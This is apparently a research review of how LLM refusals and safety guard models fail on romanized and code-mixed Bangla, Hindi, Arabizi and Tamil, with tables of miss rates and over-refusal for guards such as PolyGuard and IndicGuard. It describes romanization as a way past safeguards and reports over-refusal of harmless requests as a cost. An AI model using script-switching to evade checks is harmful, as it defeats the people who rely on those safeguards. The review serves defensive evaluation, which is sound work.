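None of the three training studies tested romanized or informally spelled text in languages that normally use another script. Their results show transfer between languages, which is only indirect evidence about transfer between written forms of the same language. The closest test by Neuwinger and colleagues used Swiss German, which has no standard spelling, but Swiss German was in the training data and a language model wrote the prompts. Yang and colleagues tested prompts containing emoji. When the emoji had an obvious meaning, LASA's harmful compliance rate was 3%, hardly different from the 4% for supervised fine-tuning.

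*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) offers more direct evidence. The researchers trained models on harmful requests translated into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and tested them in Arabizi. Two of the models, Llama and the Arabic model ALLaM, kept more of their refusals of harmful requests, but their refusal rates for harmless requests rose to 49.6% and 45.0%. Refusal carried over to Latin letters, but the models lost much of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

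The researchers suspect that training on harmful examples only in standard Arabic contributed to this, but they call it a hypothesis because they did not train a model on Arabizi for comparison. The Arabizi prompts were also synthetic, so the result may not hold for the way people really type. Human reviewers examined 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals. They judged 25 to be harmful, 9 to be refusals that still disclosed something, 6 to be confused and 4 to be safe redirections.

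Adding romanized examples to the training data is an obvious next step, but it could make the model worse at other tasks. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a multilingual model on romanized data for ordinary tasks made it worse in every language it had seen in pretraining. The same kind of fine-tuning helped a model pretrained only on English. The researchers conclude that romanized fine-tuning helps when pretraining did not cover the native scripts and hurts when it did. Most current models were pretrained on those scripts. A mixture of native and romanized examples might avoid the damage. The study did not examine refusals.

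Kabir and colleagues have trained classifiers on one written form of Bangla at a time, but no one seems to have run an equivalent experiment on a chatbot's own refusals. A researcher could train one copy of a model on harmful and harmless requests in Devanagari and another on the same requests in both Devanagari and Latin letters. Testing both copies on Devanagari, careful romanization and people's own spelling would show how far refusals carry over, as long as the test also measured over-refusal and comprehension in each form.

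## Does converting text to a standard script restore safety?

Converting romanized text to native script can restore most of the accuracy that models lose on ordinary tasks if the converter uses context to work out which words the writer meant. No published study seems to have tested whether it also restores refusals. Even a perfect converter would only bring a model back to its native-script performance, and the models Kabir and colleagues tested missed nearly half of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script.

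### Four kinds of normalization

Normalization means converting input to one standard form before the model or guard reads it. The word covers four different operations, and the table shows each one applied to *paani chaiye*, informal Hindi for "need water".

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Unicode normalization | paani chaiye |
| Spelling normalization | pani chahiye |
| Back-transliteration | पानी चाहिए |
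| Translation into English | I need water |

Unicode normalization deals with characters that have more than one encoding. The Bangla vowel sign ো, for example, can be encoded as a single code point or as a sequence of two (ে and া), and the two encodings look the same on screen. The most common form, NFC, replaces the pair with the single code point. NFKC also replaces variant characters, such as the wide Latin letters in East Asian text, with plain ones. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of Kazakh test prompts, uses NFC because inconsistent encoding can keep a program from matching identical words. Neither form changes *paani chaiye*, because basic Latin letters have one encoding and are already plain.

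Spelling normalization keeps the script but picks one spelling for each word, so *pani* and *paani* become the same tokens. There is no standard Latin spelling, so the developer has to choose one, and the right choice depends on the language. Shortening *paani* to *pani* does no harm in Hindi, but in Nepali *pani* can instead stand for पनि ("also"), so the same rule would erase a distinction that a careful writer had made.

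Back-transliteration converts romanized text back to native script. If it works, it standardizes both the script and the spelling, giving the model the kind of text it handles best in that language. Converting one letter at a time is unreliable because a Latin letter often corresponds to several native ones.

Translation also changes the language, which brings the request into the language with the most safety training. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), a filter for harmful prompts, translates every non-English prompt into English before classifying it. But translation can alter the meaning. In the example, it has to add "I" because the Hindi doesn't specify who needs water. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which "drugs" in the illegal sense became the Bangla word for medicine, so a request about a crime read like a question about pharmaceuticals.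 That error occurred when test prompts were translated from English, but a filter that translates into English could lose a harmful meaning in the same way.

### Identifying the language

Before a program can convert a message, it must detect that the message needs converting. Checking the script is easy, since each script has its own code points. If the letters are Latin, the program must then determine whether the language is English and, if not, which language it is. A converter can then rewrite the text and pass it to the guard or the chatbot.

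The expectant mother's question from the first section, *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*, illustrates these steps. The program finds only Latin letters and a numeral, and has to identify the language as Hindi despite the English word *month*. The converter then fills in the missing vowels and produces *8 month* क्या कुछ करना चाहिए क्या नहीं करना चाहिए, either keeping *month* in Latin letters or spelling it in Devanagari.

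Indian languages are harder to identify when written in Latin letters. *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, 2023) presents IndicLID, a program that identifies them in both native script and Latin letters. For romanized text, it first runs a fast classifier based on short sequences of letters, then uses a slower language model if the classifier's best guess has a probability of 0.6 or less. IndicLID was right on 98.6% of native-script sentences but only 80.4% of romanized ones.

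The table shows percentages for eight romanized languages. Recall is the share of a language's sentences that the program identifies correctly, and precision is the share of its guesses for that language that are right.

| Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Kannada | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| Bangla | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Nepali | 93.6 | 36.9 |
| Telugu | 89.5 | 95.9 |
| Marathi | 82.9 | 95.9 |
| Punjabi | 62.6 | 85.6 |
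| Hindi | 53.3 | 77.2 |
| Urdu | 46.3 | 86.9 |

IndicLID missed almost half of the Hindi sentences and more than half of the Urdu ones. It often confused Hindi with closely related languages such as Urdu, Punjabi and Maithili. Mistaking conversational Urdu for Hindi may do little damage, because the converter would produce mostly the right words in the wrong script. Mistaking Hindi for Nepali is worse, and nearly two thirds of the sentences that IndicLID labeled Nepali were in another language, partly because the test contained about eleven times as many Hindi sentences as Nepali ones.

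The people who wrote the romanized test sentences chose their own spellings. When Madhani and colleagues romanized the same sentences by machine, IndicLID's accuracy rose to 96.0%, because they had trained it on machine-romanized text. A developer who tests a conversion pipeline only on machine-romanized prompts will probably overestimate how well it works. IndicLID did worst on inputs of fewer than ten words, and its test sentences were mostly clean and in a single language, unlike many chat messages.

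Newer programs may improve on these 2023 results, but *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for language identification, still includes transliterated text among its difficult cases. Its Russian sentences appear in Latin letters under both English and Czech spelling conventions, so an identifier trained on only one convention may not recognize the other.

### Choosing the right letters

A converter usually has many possible native spellings to choose from. In the scheme that Gharami and colleagues use for Bangla, তিনি, a respectful word for "he" or "she", becomes *tini*. Going the other way, *t* could be either of two letters, *n* any of three, and each *i* could be short or long:

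2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible spellings

A dictionary eliminates most candidate spellings because they aren't words. When more than one real word remains, the converter needs the rest of the sentence to choose between them. In an Arabizi message about a delayed flight, *matar* is more likely to be مطار ("airport") than مطر ("rain").

Many converters make little use of the surrounding sentence. Gharami and colleagues review several, including IndicXlit, which was trained on 26 million word pairs in 21 languages. It was 15% more accurate than earlier systems on the Dakshina dataset, but it converts each word separately. Kirov and colleagues used the surrounding sentence and lowered the word error rate on the same dataset by 3.3 percentage points.

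Another team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to convert whole sentences of romanized Hindi. The output scored 88.7 out of 100 on BLEU when compared character by character, but only 62.9 word by word. The model evidently got most letters right but misspelled a fair number of words. The training data, from Dakshina, is tidier than most social media posts. BanglaTLit, with 42,700 annotated pairs from sources such as Facebook and YouTube, is closer to everyday typing but covers only Bangla.

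### Two experiments with opposite results

Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert their romanized health messages, once into native script and once into English. GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B then sorted the converted messages by urgency. Jawad and colleagues used a fixed table of letters to turn romanized Bangla back into Bangla script, and two models then translated the result into English.

The share of the gap that conversion recovers is

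share recovered = (converted score − romanized score) ÷ (native score − romanized score)

For Qwen3 and native script, the share is (78.0 − 70.5) ÷ (78.2 − 70.5) = 7.5 ÷ 7.7, or 97%. The health scores in the table are weighted F1 and the translation scores are chrF++, so only the shares are comparable between the two experiments.

| Task and conversion | Model | Native | Romanized | Converted | Share recovered |
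|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health messages, GPT-4o to native script | Qwen3-80B | 78.2 | 70.5 | 78.0 | 97% |
| | GPT-4o | 78.5 | 75.9 | 80.1 | 162% |
| Health messages, GPT-4o to English | Qwen3-80B | 78.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 86% |
| | GPT-4o | 78.5 | 75.9 | 78.9 | 115% |
| Bangla dialects, fixed letter table | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.13 | 57.81 | 55.57 | −52% |
| | Mistral-7B | 29.35 | 23.17 | 22.52 | −11% |

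Shares above 100% are possible because the native-script health messages were different messages from different people and may have been harder to classify. GPT-4o's gap was also only 2.6 points, so a small change in its score changes the share a lot. The improvement itself is stronger evidence because it compares the same messages before and after conversion, with Qwen3 rising from 70.5 to 78.0.

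GPT-4o's score rose by 4.2 points when it classified messages that it had converted itself. It could evidently extract more from the romanized text than it used when classifying that text directly. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can understand a romanized message and still handle it worse. However, part of the gain may come from processing each message twice.

The fixed letter table did more harm than good. After the round trip, between 14% and 21% of the characters were wrong, and 2% to 14% of the sentences matched the original exactly. If errors fell at random, between 53% and 69% of five-letter words would contain at least one. A misspelled word in Bangla script may be even less familiar to a model than its common Latin spelling, which would explain why both models did better with the romanized text.

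Jawad and colleagues blame the information lost in romanization, but their test shows that the loss is irreversible only for a converter that looks at letters in isolation. A conversion table turns every *n* into the same Bangla letter, so a table that uses ন will misspell কারণ ("reason"), which ends in ণ. GPT-4o can often infer the intended word from the rest of the message and spell it correctly.

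The two experiments probably differ in more than the type of converter. A model can still label a health message correctly if one or two words are wrong, whereas a translation score falls with each mistake. Jawad and colleagues also used regional dialects, whose words are harder to guess from context because they appear less often in training data. Running GPT-4o and the fixed table on the same sentences would show how much the converter matters.

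Translation can also hurt performance on text that a model already handles well. When GPT-4o translated the native-script health messages into English, Qwen3's score fell from 78.2 to 75.1. A pipeline that translates every non-English prompt, as *Sentra-Guard* does, may therefore lose accuracy on native-script requests while gaining it on romanized ones.

### Better scores, fewer emergencies

An overall score can rise even as results get worse in the cases that matter most. Khullar and colleagues also tried a single prompt that tells the model to rewrite a message in clean native script, reason about it and then choose a label. They applied it to every message and, separately, to only those the model had first labeled "insufficient information". The table shows the results for romanized messages.

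| Method | GPT-4o, weighted F1 | GPT-4o, emergencies found | Qwen3-80B, weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B, emergencies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 75.9 | 64.3% | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Every message | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Only unclear messages | 82.5 | 69.3% | 76.4 | 71.5% |

With GPT-4o, converting every message raised the overall score by 1.8 points but reduced the share of emergencies found by 12.6 points. The share fell in five of the six languages. In Kannada it dropped from 61.2% to 40.3%.

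Khullar and colleagues attribute this to normalization. The change of script can't be the full explanation, because the share of emergencies GPT-4o found also fell from 60.6% to 53.9% among native-script messages, which were already in the right script. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause either. In an earlier comparison on 500 messages, GPT-4o found 60% of emergencies with it and 61% without. Perhaps rewriting a message in cleaner language makes symptoms sound less urgent, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

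Converting only the unclear messages worked much better, partly because the method keeps every "emergency" label from the first pass. The second pass can find more emergencies without losing any, but it may also raise more false alarms.

This approach would be difficult to copy in a safety filter because it depends on the model indicating that a message is unclear. In BanglaShield, the models had no "unclear" label, and they usually called a romanized prompt safe when they detected nothing wrong. A filter that converted only uncertain cases could let those prompts through. It would be safer to check both the original and the converted text and block a request if either looks harmful. Then a bad conversion couldn't hide harm the filter had recognized in the original, though the filter would have to run twice and would probably block more harmless requests.

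### When the converter gets it wrong

The choice of translator can change how a model labels a post. Kara-Isitt and colleagues compared translators on 125 posts, which models labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. Depending on the model, the Google Translate and NLLB-200 versions of a post received the same label only 76.8% to 86.4% of the time. With GPT-4o, the share of posts that looked normal in Urdu but harmful in English was 2.4% using Google's translations and 5.6% using NLLB-200's, a difference of only four posts.

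A language model used as a converter may also refuse to convert. In the main experiment, where each model translated the posts itself, the models refused 29 times, including 23 refusals by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's refusals covered only about 0.5% of its posts, but a model is most likely to refuse the posts that most need checking. Kara-Isitt and colleagues left the refused posts out of their analysis. A working service would need a rule for them, such as blocking the message or sending the original to the guard.

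Errors in identification and conversion add up. Suppose a program recognizes 94% of romanized Bangla, as IndicLID did, and the converter preserves the meaning of 90% of what it receives. About 85% of requests (0.94 × 0.90) then reach the guard in good Bangla script. If the guard performs like the average model in BanglaShield, it misses 47.0% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters:

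0.85 × 47.0% + 0.15 × 63.4% ≈ 49.5%

The pipeline would recover most of the loss in this case. The calculation assumes that a failed conversion is no worse than leaving the text unconverted, which is optimistic given the results with the fixed letter table. The benefit could be much smaller for Hindi, where IndicLID recognized only 53% of sentences.

### Mixed languages, cost and delay

Code-mixed messages are harder to convert because each word may need different treatment. Gharami and colleagues describe an older system that identifies the language of every word before converting it, with 70% to 80% accuracy across five language pairs. If a converter treats an English word as Hindi, it may produce a different Hindi word or an odd Devanagari spelling. That could remove a clue that the message is harmful, since safety training contains far more English than Hindi.

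Translation avoids mixing scripts, but it may help with a message in one language and still fail on one that combines two. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite Dey and colleagues, who got better results in three South Asian languages by translating the input into English first. They also cite Chan and colleagues, who found translation ineffective for code-mixed posts.

Conversion also adds delay, because the guard can't start until the converter has finished. IndicLID processed about ten romanized sentences per second, compared with roughly 30,000 in native script, mainly because many romanized sentences needed its slower model. A tenth of a second hardly matters to one user but adds up for a service that handles millions of messages. Dedicated converters can be small. IndicXlit has 11 million parameters, and Gharami and colleagues' model has 60 million. A large language model needs more computation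 but can use more context.

Converting only unclear messages, rather than all messages, reduced the number of tokens written by 24% for GPT-4o (from 329,000 to 249,000) and by 52% for Qwen3 (from 668,000 to 319,000). In their text, Khullar and colleagues instead claim reductions of 76% and 85%, which are close to the shares of messages that skipped the second step.

A developer also has to decide whether the chatbot should receive the converted text. If only the guard receives it, the chatbot's refusals stay as weak as before. If the chatbot also receives it, the chatbot may answer in native script, which some people who type in Latin letters can't read. Asking the chatbot to answer in Latin letters brings back the writing problems that Sharma and colleagues found.

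### What conversion might do to refusals

Neither of the two main experiments measured refusal. The most suggestive result comes from Kabir and colleagues, who trained a classifier only on Bangla script. Its macro-F1 score was 87.2 on that script and 39.4 on romanized prompts. A perfect converter could in principle recover the difference of almost 48 points, but the researchers didn't test one.

If a successful conversion restored native-script behavior, GPT-4.1 mini would comply with fewer harmful requests, but Command A+ would comply with more because it would understand more of them.

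BanglaShield's paired prompts would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could convert the romanized versions with each of three methods (a fixed letter table, a context-aware converter, and translation into English), then measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. They would also need messages romanized by people, because BanglaShield's machine-romanized prompts may be much easier to convert than text typed quickly on a phone.

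## Can a safety classifier be trained to hold across scripts?

A safety classifier can work almost equally well in two scripts if it is trained on both, at least when a program romanizes the text. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on all three written forms of Bangla, and it did nearly as well in Latin letters as in Bangla script. A version trained only on Bangla script mislabeled more than half of the romanized prompts. Nobody seems to have tested such a classifier on harmful requests that people romanized themselves.

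### How a guard model is built

A guard model can filter inputs, deciding whether a request reaches the chatbot, or filter outputs, checking the answer before the user sees it. LionGuard 2, a safety module that Singapore's government offers its developers, can do either (Tan, Chua et al., *LionGuard 2*, 2025).

Training a safety classifier requires a pretrained model and many labeled examples. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) machine-translated an English collection of requests and answers into 16 other languages. Two models labeled the English examples, a third settled most disagreements, and the translations kept the English labels. They added about 430,000 examples from real conversations with chatbots, which brought the total to 1.91 million. They then fine-tuned general language models, including Qwen2.5 7B, to state whether a request is harmful, whether the answer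 is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *IndicGuard*, which covers English and ten Indian languages. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on about 25,000 examples per language, mostly produced with Google Translate. On their own test, the resulting classifier does almost as well on Bangla requests (F1 of 87.8 out of 100) as on English ones (89.1).

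Translation programs normally write Hindi and Bangla in native script. Translated data therefore teach a guard a new language without its romanized form.

### Existing guards on romanized Bangla

Kabir and colleagues tested both guards and Meta's Llama Guard 3 on the same 2,049 prompts they had used for the chatbots. The table shows percentages.

| Guard | Unsafe-as-safe, Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized | Safe prompts flagged, Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
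|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19.8 |

Romanization roughly doubled the unsafe-as-safe rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard. Llama Guard 3 seems to have improved, but only because it flagged more of everything. It caught 5.5 points more of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 18.8 points more of the safe ones. A fairer measure is

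separation = share of unsafe prompts flagged − share of safe prompts flagged

All three guards got worse by this measure. Romanization lowered the separation from 65.0 points to 34.0 for PolyGuard, from 59.1 to 32.4 for IndicGuard, and from 41.7 to 28.4 for Llama Guard 3.

Both guards flagged fewer prompts in Latin letters even when the requests were severe. PolyGuard flagged 83.8% of severe prompts in Bangla script and 55.5% in Latin letters, while IndicGuard flagged 83.6% and 48.5%. Some of the other missed prompts are merely offensive, and a guard's own rules may permit those.

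PolyGuard was trained on 17 languages, including Hindi but not Bangla. It still separated unsafe from safe prompts in Bangla script better than IndicGuard, which was trained on Bangla, so its training evidently carried over to a new language and script. The training carried over much less well to romanized text, although most of PolyGuard's training languages use the Latin alphabet.

IndicGuard's false alarms in Bangla script (10.6%) are also hard to reconcile with the claim by Bramhecha and colleagues that it never refuses harmless prompts. They base this claim on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that combines harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones for contrast. Their percentages match a count of 449 unsafe prompts and one safe prompt, but the standard set has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. If they used the standard set, at least 63 of the 263 refusals that their figures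 imply must have been of safe prompts.

### Letting a model filter its own input

A developer without a guard could ask the chatbot to classify each request first and refuse whatever it labels harmful or severe. Kabir and colleagues simulated this by combining each chatbot's labels with its answers to the same prompts, and did the same with the three guards' labels. The table gives percentages averaged over the six chatbots.

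| Filter | Harmful compliance, Bangla script | Harmful compliance, romanized | Offensive prompts blocked, Bangla script | Offensive prompts blocked, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 34.0 | – | – |
| The model's own label | 30.2 | 29.1 | 26.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.5 | 19.3 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| PolyGuard | 19.6 | 22.5 | 62.1 | 28.7 |
| IndicGuard | 16.5 | 22.6 | 63.1 | 29.6 |

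Self-filtering lowered harmful compliance by only about five percentage points in either script. The choice of model made more difference. In Bangla script, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 24.3% of harmful requests without any filter, a lower rate than any of the other five models had with self-filtering.

It isn't surprising that a model's own filter adds little, because a model that underrates a request when classifying it will often underrate it when answering. The separate guards share some of this weakness. In Bangla script, PolyGuard let through about 31% of the harmful and severe requests, and the chatbots complied with 35.8%. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, harmful compliance behind the guard would be

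0.31 × 35.8% ≈ 11%

The actual rate was 19.6%. The requests that the guard misses are disproportionately the ones that chatbots answer. Some of these may be harmless requests that were mislabeled, since nobody checked the labels one by one. If the rest are harmful, a guard and a chatbot together protect less well than their separate scores suggest.

### Training on one written form at a time

Kabir and colleagues built their own classifier on MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter encoder, which turns a whole text into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. A small added layer converts those numbers into one of BanglaShield's four labels. They fine-tuned MuRIL on 7,172 prompts in each written form and kept translations and near-copies of training prompts out of the test set.

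They also trained a separate copy on each form alone. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the four labels' F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

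Training the classifier on either Bangla script or code-mixed prompts, which keep most of their words in Bangla script, helped it with the other. Neither helped much with prompts in Latin letters, and training on those helped just as little with Bangla script. Training on all three forms together did not worsen its performance on any of them, and the combined classifier let through no more than 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form.

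These results also suggest a cause for the failure. The romanized copy reached 80.2, so the encoder can extract enough from romanized Bangla to classify it. The copy trained on Bangla script started from the same encoder but scored 39.4, apparently because it had learned to connect the labels with Bangla-script tokens more than with meaning, as the surface-form hypothesis predicts. This was a small classifier, though, and a chatbot's refusals may transfer better.

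The failure is more striking because MuRIL's developers had pretrained it partly on pairs of native-script sentences and their transliterations, which should lead it to represent both in the same way. Even so, training on labels in one script did not transfer to the other. The pretraining may still explain why a few thousand romanized examples sufficed. An encoder without it might need many more, but Kabir and colleagues did not try another encoder.

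Each classifier in the experiment comes from a single training run, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. The combined classifier was also trained on three times as much text as the others, which may account for part of its gain on romanized prompts (80.2 to 84.4). Kabir and colleagues conclude that a safety classifier needs romanized data plus at least one of the other forms, but they didn't train one on exactly two forms.

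### What the classifier may have recognized

The combined classifier beat the best language model by more than 42 points in every written form. Much of that lead probably comes from its training on thousands of prompts labeled by the test's rules, whereas the language models received four label names and no examples. Even the copy trained only on Bangla script did better on romanized prompts (39.4) than the average language model (30.7).

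The safe prompts are an even bigger problem. Of the 698 in the test set, 576 are the product complaints built from templates, and complaints built from the same templates appear in the training data. Imagine a classifier that labels every product complaint safe and everything else unsafe. Counting only safe against unsafe, it would be right on

(576 + 1,351) ÷ 2,049 = 94.0%

of the prompts, with an unsafe-as-safe rate of zero. Recognizing a few stock phrases is enough for that, and it should be easy in any script.

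The real classifier does more. Kabir and colleagues don't report its false alarm rate, but the other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 17 safe prompts in Bangla script and 24 in Latin letters. It labeled every product complaint correctly, so all of these errors fall on the other 122 safe prompts, the only ones that resemble ordinary questions. Its false alarm rate on those prompts is therefore roughly 14% in Bangla script and 20% in Latin letters. The six language models wrongly flagged only about 4% and 6% of the same prompts, though they missed far more of the unsafe ones.

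LinguaSafe is the only large source with prompts under all four labels, so its results are a better guide than the overall score. On LinguaSafe, the classifier correctly labeled 78.3% of prompts in Bangla script and 72.8% in Latin letters. The loss from romanization is still modest, so the main finding holds when the product complaints are excluded.

The classifier may not work on Bangla that people romanize themselves. One translation model romanized every prompt for both training and testing, and it probably spells a word much the same way each time. People spell the same Bangla word in several ways, and a classifier that has learned one spelling may not recognize the others.

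### Text that people typed

The closest test on text typed by people concerns hate speech. *BanTH* (Haider, Shifat and colleagues, 2024) presents 37,350 romanized Bangla comments from YouTube, labeled by native speakers who write this way themselves. MuRIL, fine-tuned on these comments, scored 75.3 macro-F1 at separating hateful comments from others, lower than the 84.4 in Kabir and colleagues' test even though this task has only two labels.

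The two scores aren't directly comparable, because hateful comments differ from requests to a chatbot and people disagree about what counts as hate. But the harmless comments here come from the same comment sections as the hateful ones, so a guard can't use a template to tell them apart. A score in the seventies may therefore be closer to what a guard would achieve on real messages.

MuRIL's pretraining on transliterated pairs gave it no visible advantage on this text. BanglaBERT, an encoder trained for Bangla, scored 76.5, and the multilingual XLM-R scored 77.4. Haider and colleagues also tested encoders with extra pretraining on 243,000 unlabeled romanized Bangla texts. The extra pretraining raised the multilingual encoder mBERT from 75.0 to 77.4 and BanglaBERT to 77.1, but lowered XLM-R to 77.0. Every encoder they trained on the labeled comments beat GPT-4o, which scored at most 70.7 across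 the prompts tried. Labeled examples in the right written form evidently mattered more than the choice of encoder.

Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Singapore, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The same small classifier averaged an F1 of 80.3 when trained on comments from local forums, 45.3 when trained on public English safety data, and 81.5 when trained on both. They also had a language model translate local comments into Malay and Tamil, but dropped the translations because they lowered the scores. They suspect that some of the toxicity was lost in translation.

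LionGuard 2 also coped well with misspelling. When the researchers made five copies of each test message and randomly changed the capitalization, punctuation and spelling, its F1 fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while that of OpenAI's moderation system fell from 64.0 to 52.2. But random errors don't represent informal romanization well. Someone who writes *krna* for *karna* drops a vowel that a reader can supply, and many other people drop the same one. A guard could learn such habits from real messages but not from random errors.

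Hassan and Hossain built a safety filter that accounts for spelling variation. It keeps the original prompt and adds rewritten versions, with Bangla-script hints for common romanized words and standard forms for common misspellings. A simple statistical model then checks all the versions for telltale words and short character strings. After training on only 1,664 examples, the filter caught 88.5% of unsafe prompts across six kinds of Bangla.

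This filter blocked many harmless prompts. With it in front of the small model TigerLLM-1B, 8.8% of the 204 unsafe prompts got through, and 78.2% of all 354 responses were correct. These figures imply that about 59 of the 150 harmless prompts, or 39%, were refused. The romanized prompts came from fixed rules, so this result doesn't show how the filter would handle real typing either.

### When English words do the work

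A guard can do well on romanized messages because they contain English. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) tested models that send customer messages to the billing department, the technical department or neither. The test has 322 messages in the native scripts of 12 languages and 156 that mix English with romanized Hindi, romanized Arabic or Spanish. The table gives the accuracy of four models as percentages.

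| Model | Native scripts | Mixed with English |
|---|---|---|
| English model | 61.2 | 84.6 |
| English model, fine-tuned | 73.6 | 96.2 |
| Multilingual model | 77.3 | 79.5 |
| Multilingual model, fine-tuned | 96.6 | 96.2 |

The fine-tuned English model did as well as the best multilingual one on messages that mixed English with another language, but far worse on native scripts. It got all 51 Arabizi messages right but averaged 44.7% across Arabic, Bangla, Tamil and Korean in their own scripts. It probably relied on English words, since a message containing "refund" or "invoice" is easy to sort even if the rest is in another language. Khan and K S warn against treating a high score on mixed text as evidence of multilingual competence. The same caution applies to a guard that does well on mixed Hindi and English, because a harmful request may contain no English words for it to rely on.

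Language models wrote all of these messages, and the task has nothing to do with safety. The samples are also small. Khan and K S, for example, found no reliable link between accuracy and tokens per character, but with only 12 languages they could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Errors in the other direction

In BanglaShield, romanization mostly made guards miss harm. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) found the opposite for Tamil in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*. They trained a hate speech detector on English and tested it on 3,017 posts in English, in mixed Tamil and English, and in Tamil. The system passes posts that score below 0.031, flags those above 0.80, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

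| Outcome | English | Mixed Tamil and English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Posts sent to a reviewer | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |

The decision changed for 26.5% of posts when the wording changed from English to the mixed form. One harmless post, "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim", went to a reviewer when written in English but was flagged automatically in mixed Tamil. Fewer hateful posts got through in the mixed form, but the reviewers' workload doubled, and people who write in mixed Tamil would wait longer for their posts to appear.

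The difference from Bangla may come down to how a classifier labels text it can't interpret. This detector allowed a post only if it rated the post as very likely harmless, so unfamiliar wording often pushed the score above the 0.031 threshold. PolyGuard and IndicGuard output only a yes or a no, and they seem to default to "safe" when they detect nothing harmful. Developers can't assume that a threshold set on English text will mean the same thing in another written form.

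Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried sending a post to a reviewer whenever its English and mixed versions led to different decisions. This cut the rate of harmless posts wrongly flagged from 10.4% to 4.6% and the rate of missed hate to 0.3%, but sent 35.5% of posts to reviewers. A working system would first have to translate or transliterate each post to get the second version. A program generated the mixed text, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of it, so real posts could be harder to classify.

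### Better data and the price of blocking

A guard that works across scripts needs romanized requests in its training data, and enough of them should come from people for the guard to see the spellings they use. Translating an English safety collection into more languages isn't enough. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that human text works best as an addition to translated data. When they trained PolyGuard's Qwen version only on real conversations, it scored 64.7 on their benchmark of translated requests, compared with 85.0 for translated data alone and 83.8 for both. On a collection of other safety tests, adding real conversations raised the share of unsafe texts it caught from 79.8% to 81.3%.

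Training a safety classifier requires harmless examples as much as harmful ones, and both should cover the same subjects, such as medicines, weapons and politics, in the same written forms. Otherwise the classifier can learn to treat Latin letters, or any mention of poison, as a sign of harm. Developers also need harmless romanized text to choose a threshold, and they should test on text from people or romanization programs that contributed nothing to the training data.

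False alarms add up because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 romanized Bangla requests, 100 of them unsafe. The rates from Kabir and colleagues' test would give roughly these results.

| Guard | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 40 | 550 |
| IndicGuard | 37 | 470 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48 | 1,960 |
| Combined classifier, if harmless requests resemble all the safe test prompts | 100 | 340 |
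| Combined classifier, if they resemble the 122 that aren't product complaints | 100 | 1,950 |

The last two rows describe the same classifier. Whether it blocks 3% or 20% of harmless requests depends on what people ask, and 122 prompts are too few to tell which rate to expect. Ordinary requests may well be easier to classify than those prompts, some of which were deliberately ambiguous. A developer could also block only requests the classifier labels harmful or severe and let through those it labels offensive. Until someone runs the classifier on a large sample of harmless messages that people typed in Latin letters, we know little about whether it would block too many of them for a service to use it, despite its near-perfect detection rate.

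## Would byte-level models or another tokenizer remove the problem?

Byte-level models or another tokenizer probably wouldn't remove the problem on their own. In the closest matched comparison, a byte-level model handled misspelling better than most models with ordinary tokenizers, but it had no consistent advantage on romanized text. No published study seems to have measured whether a byte-level chatbot refuses harmful requests equally well in two scripts.

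### The same greeting in bytes

The Hindi greeting नमस्ते has six code points, and each takes three bytes in UTF-8. The table shows the bytes in hexadecimal, next to those of two romanized spellings.

| Written form | Bytes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| नमस्ते | E0 A4 A8, E0 A4 AE, E0 A4 B8, E0 A5 8D, E0 A4 A4, E0 A5 87 | 18 |
| namaste | 6E 61 6D 61 73 74 65 | 7 |
| namste | 6E 61 6D 73 74 65 | 6 |

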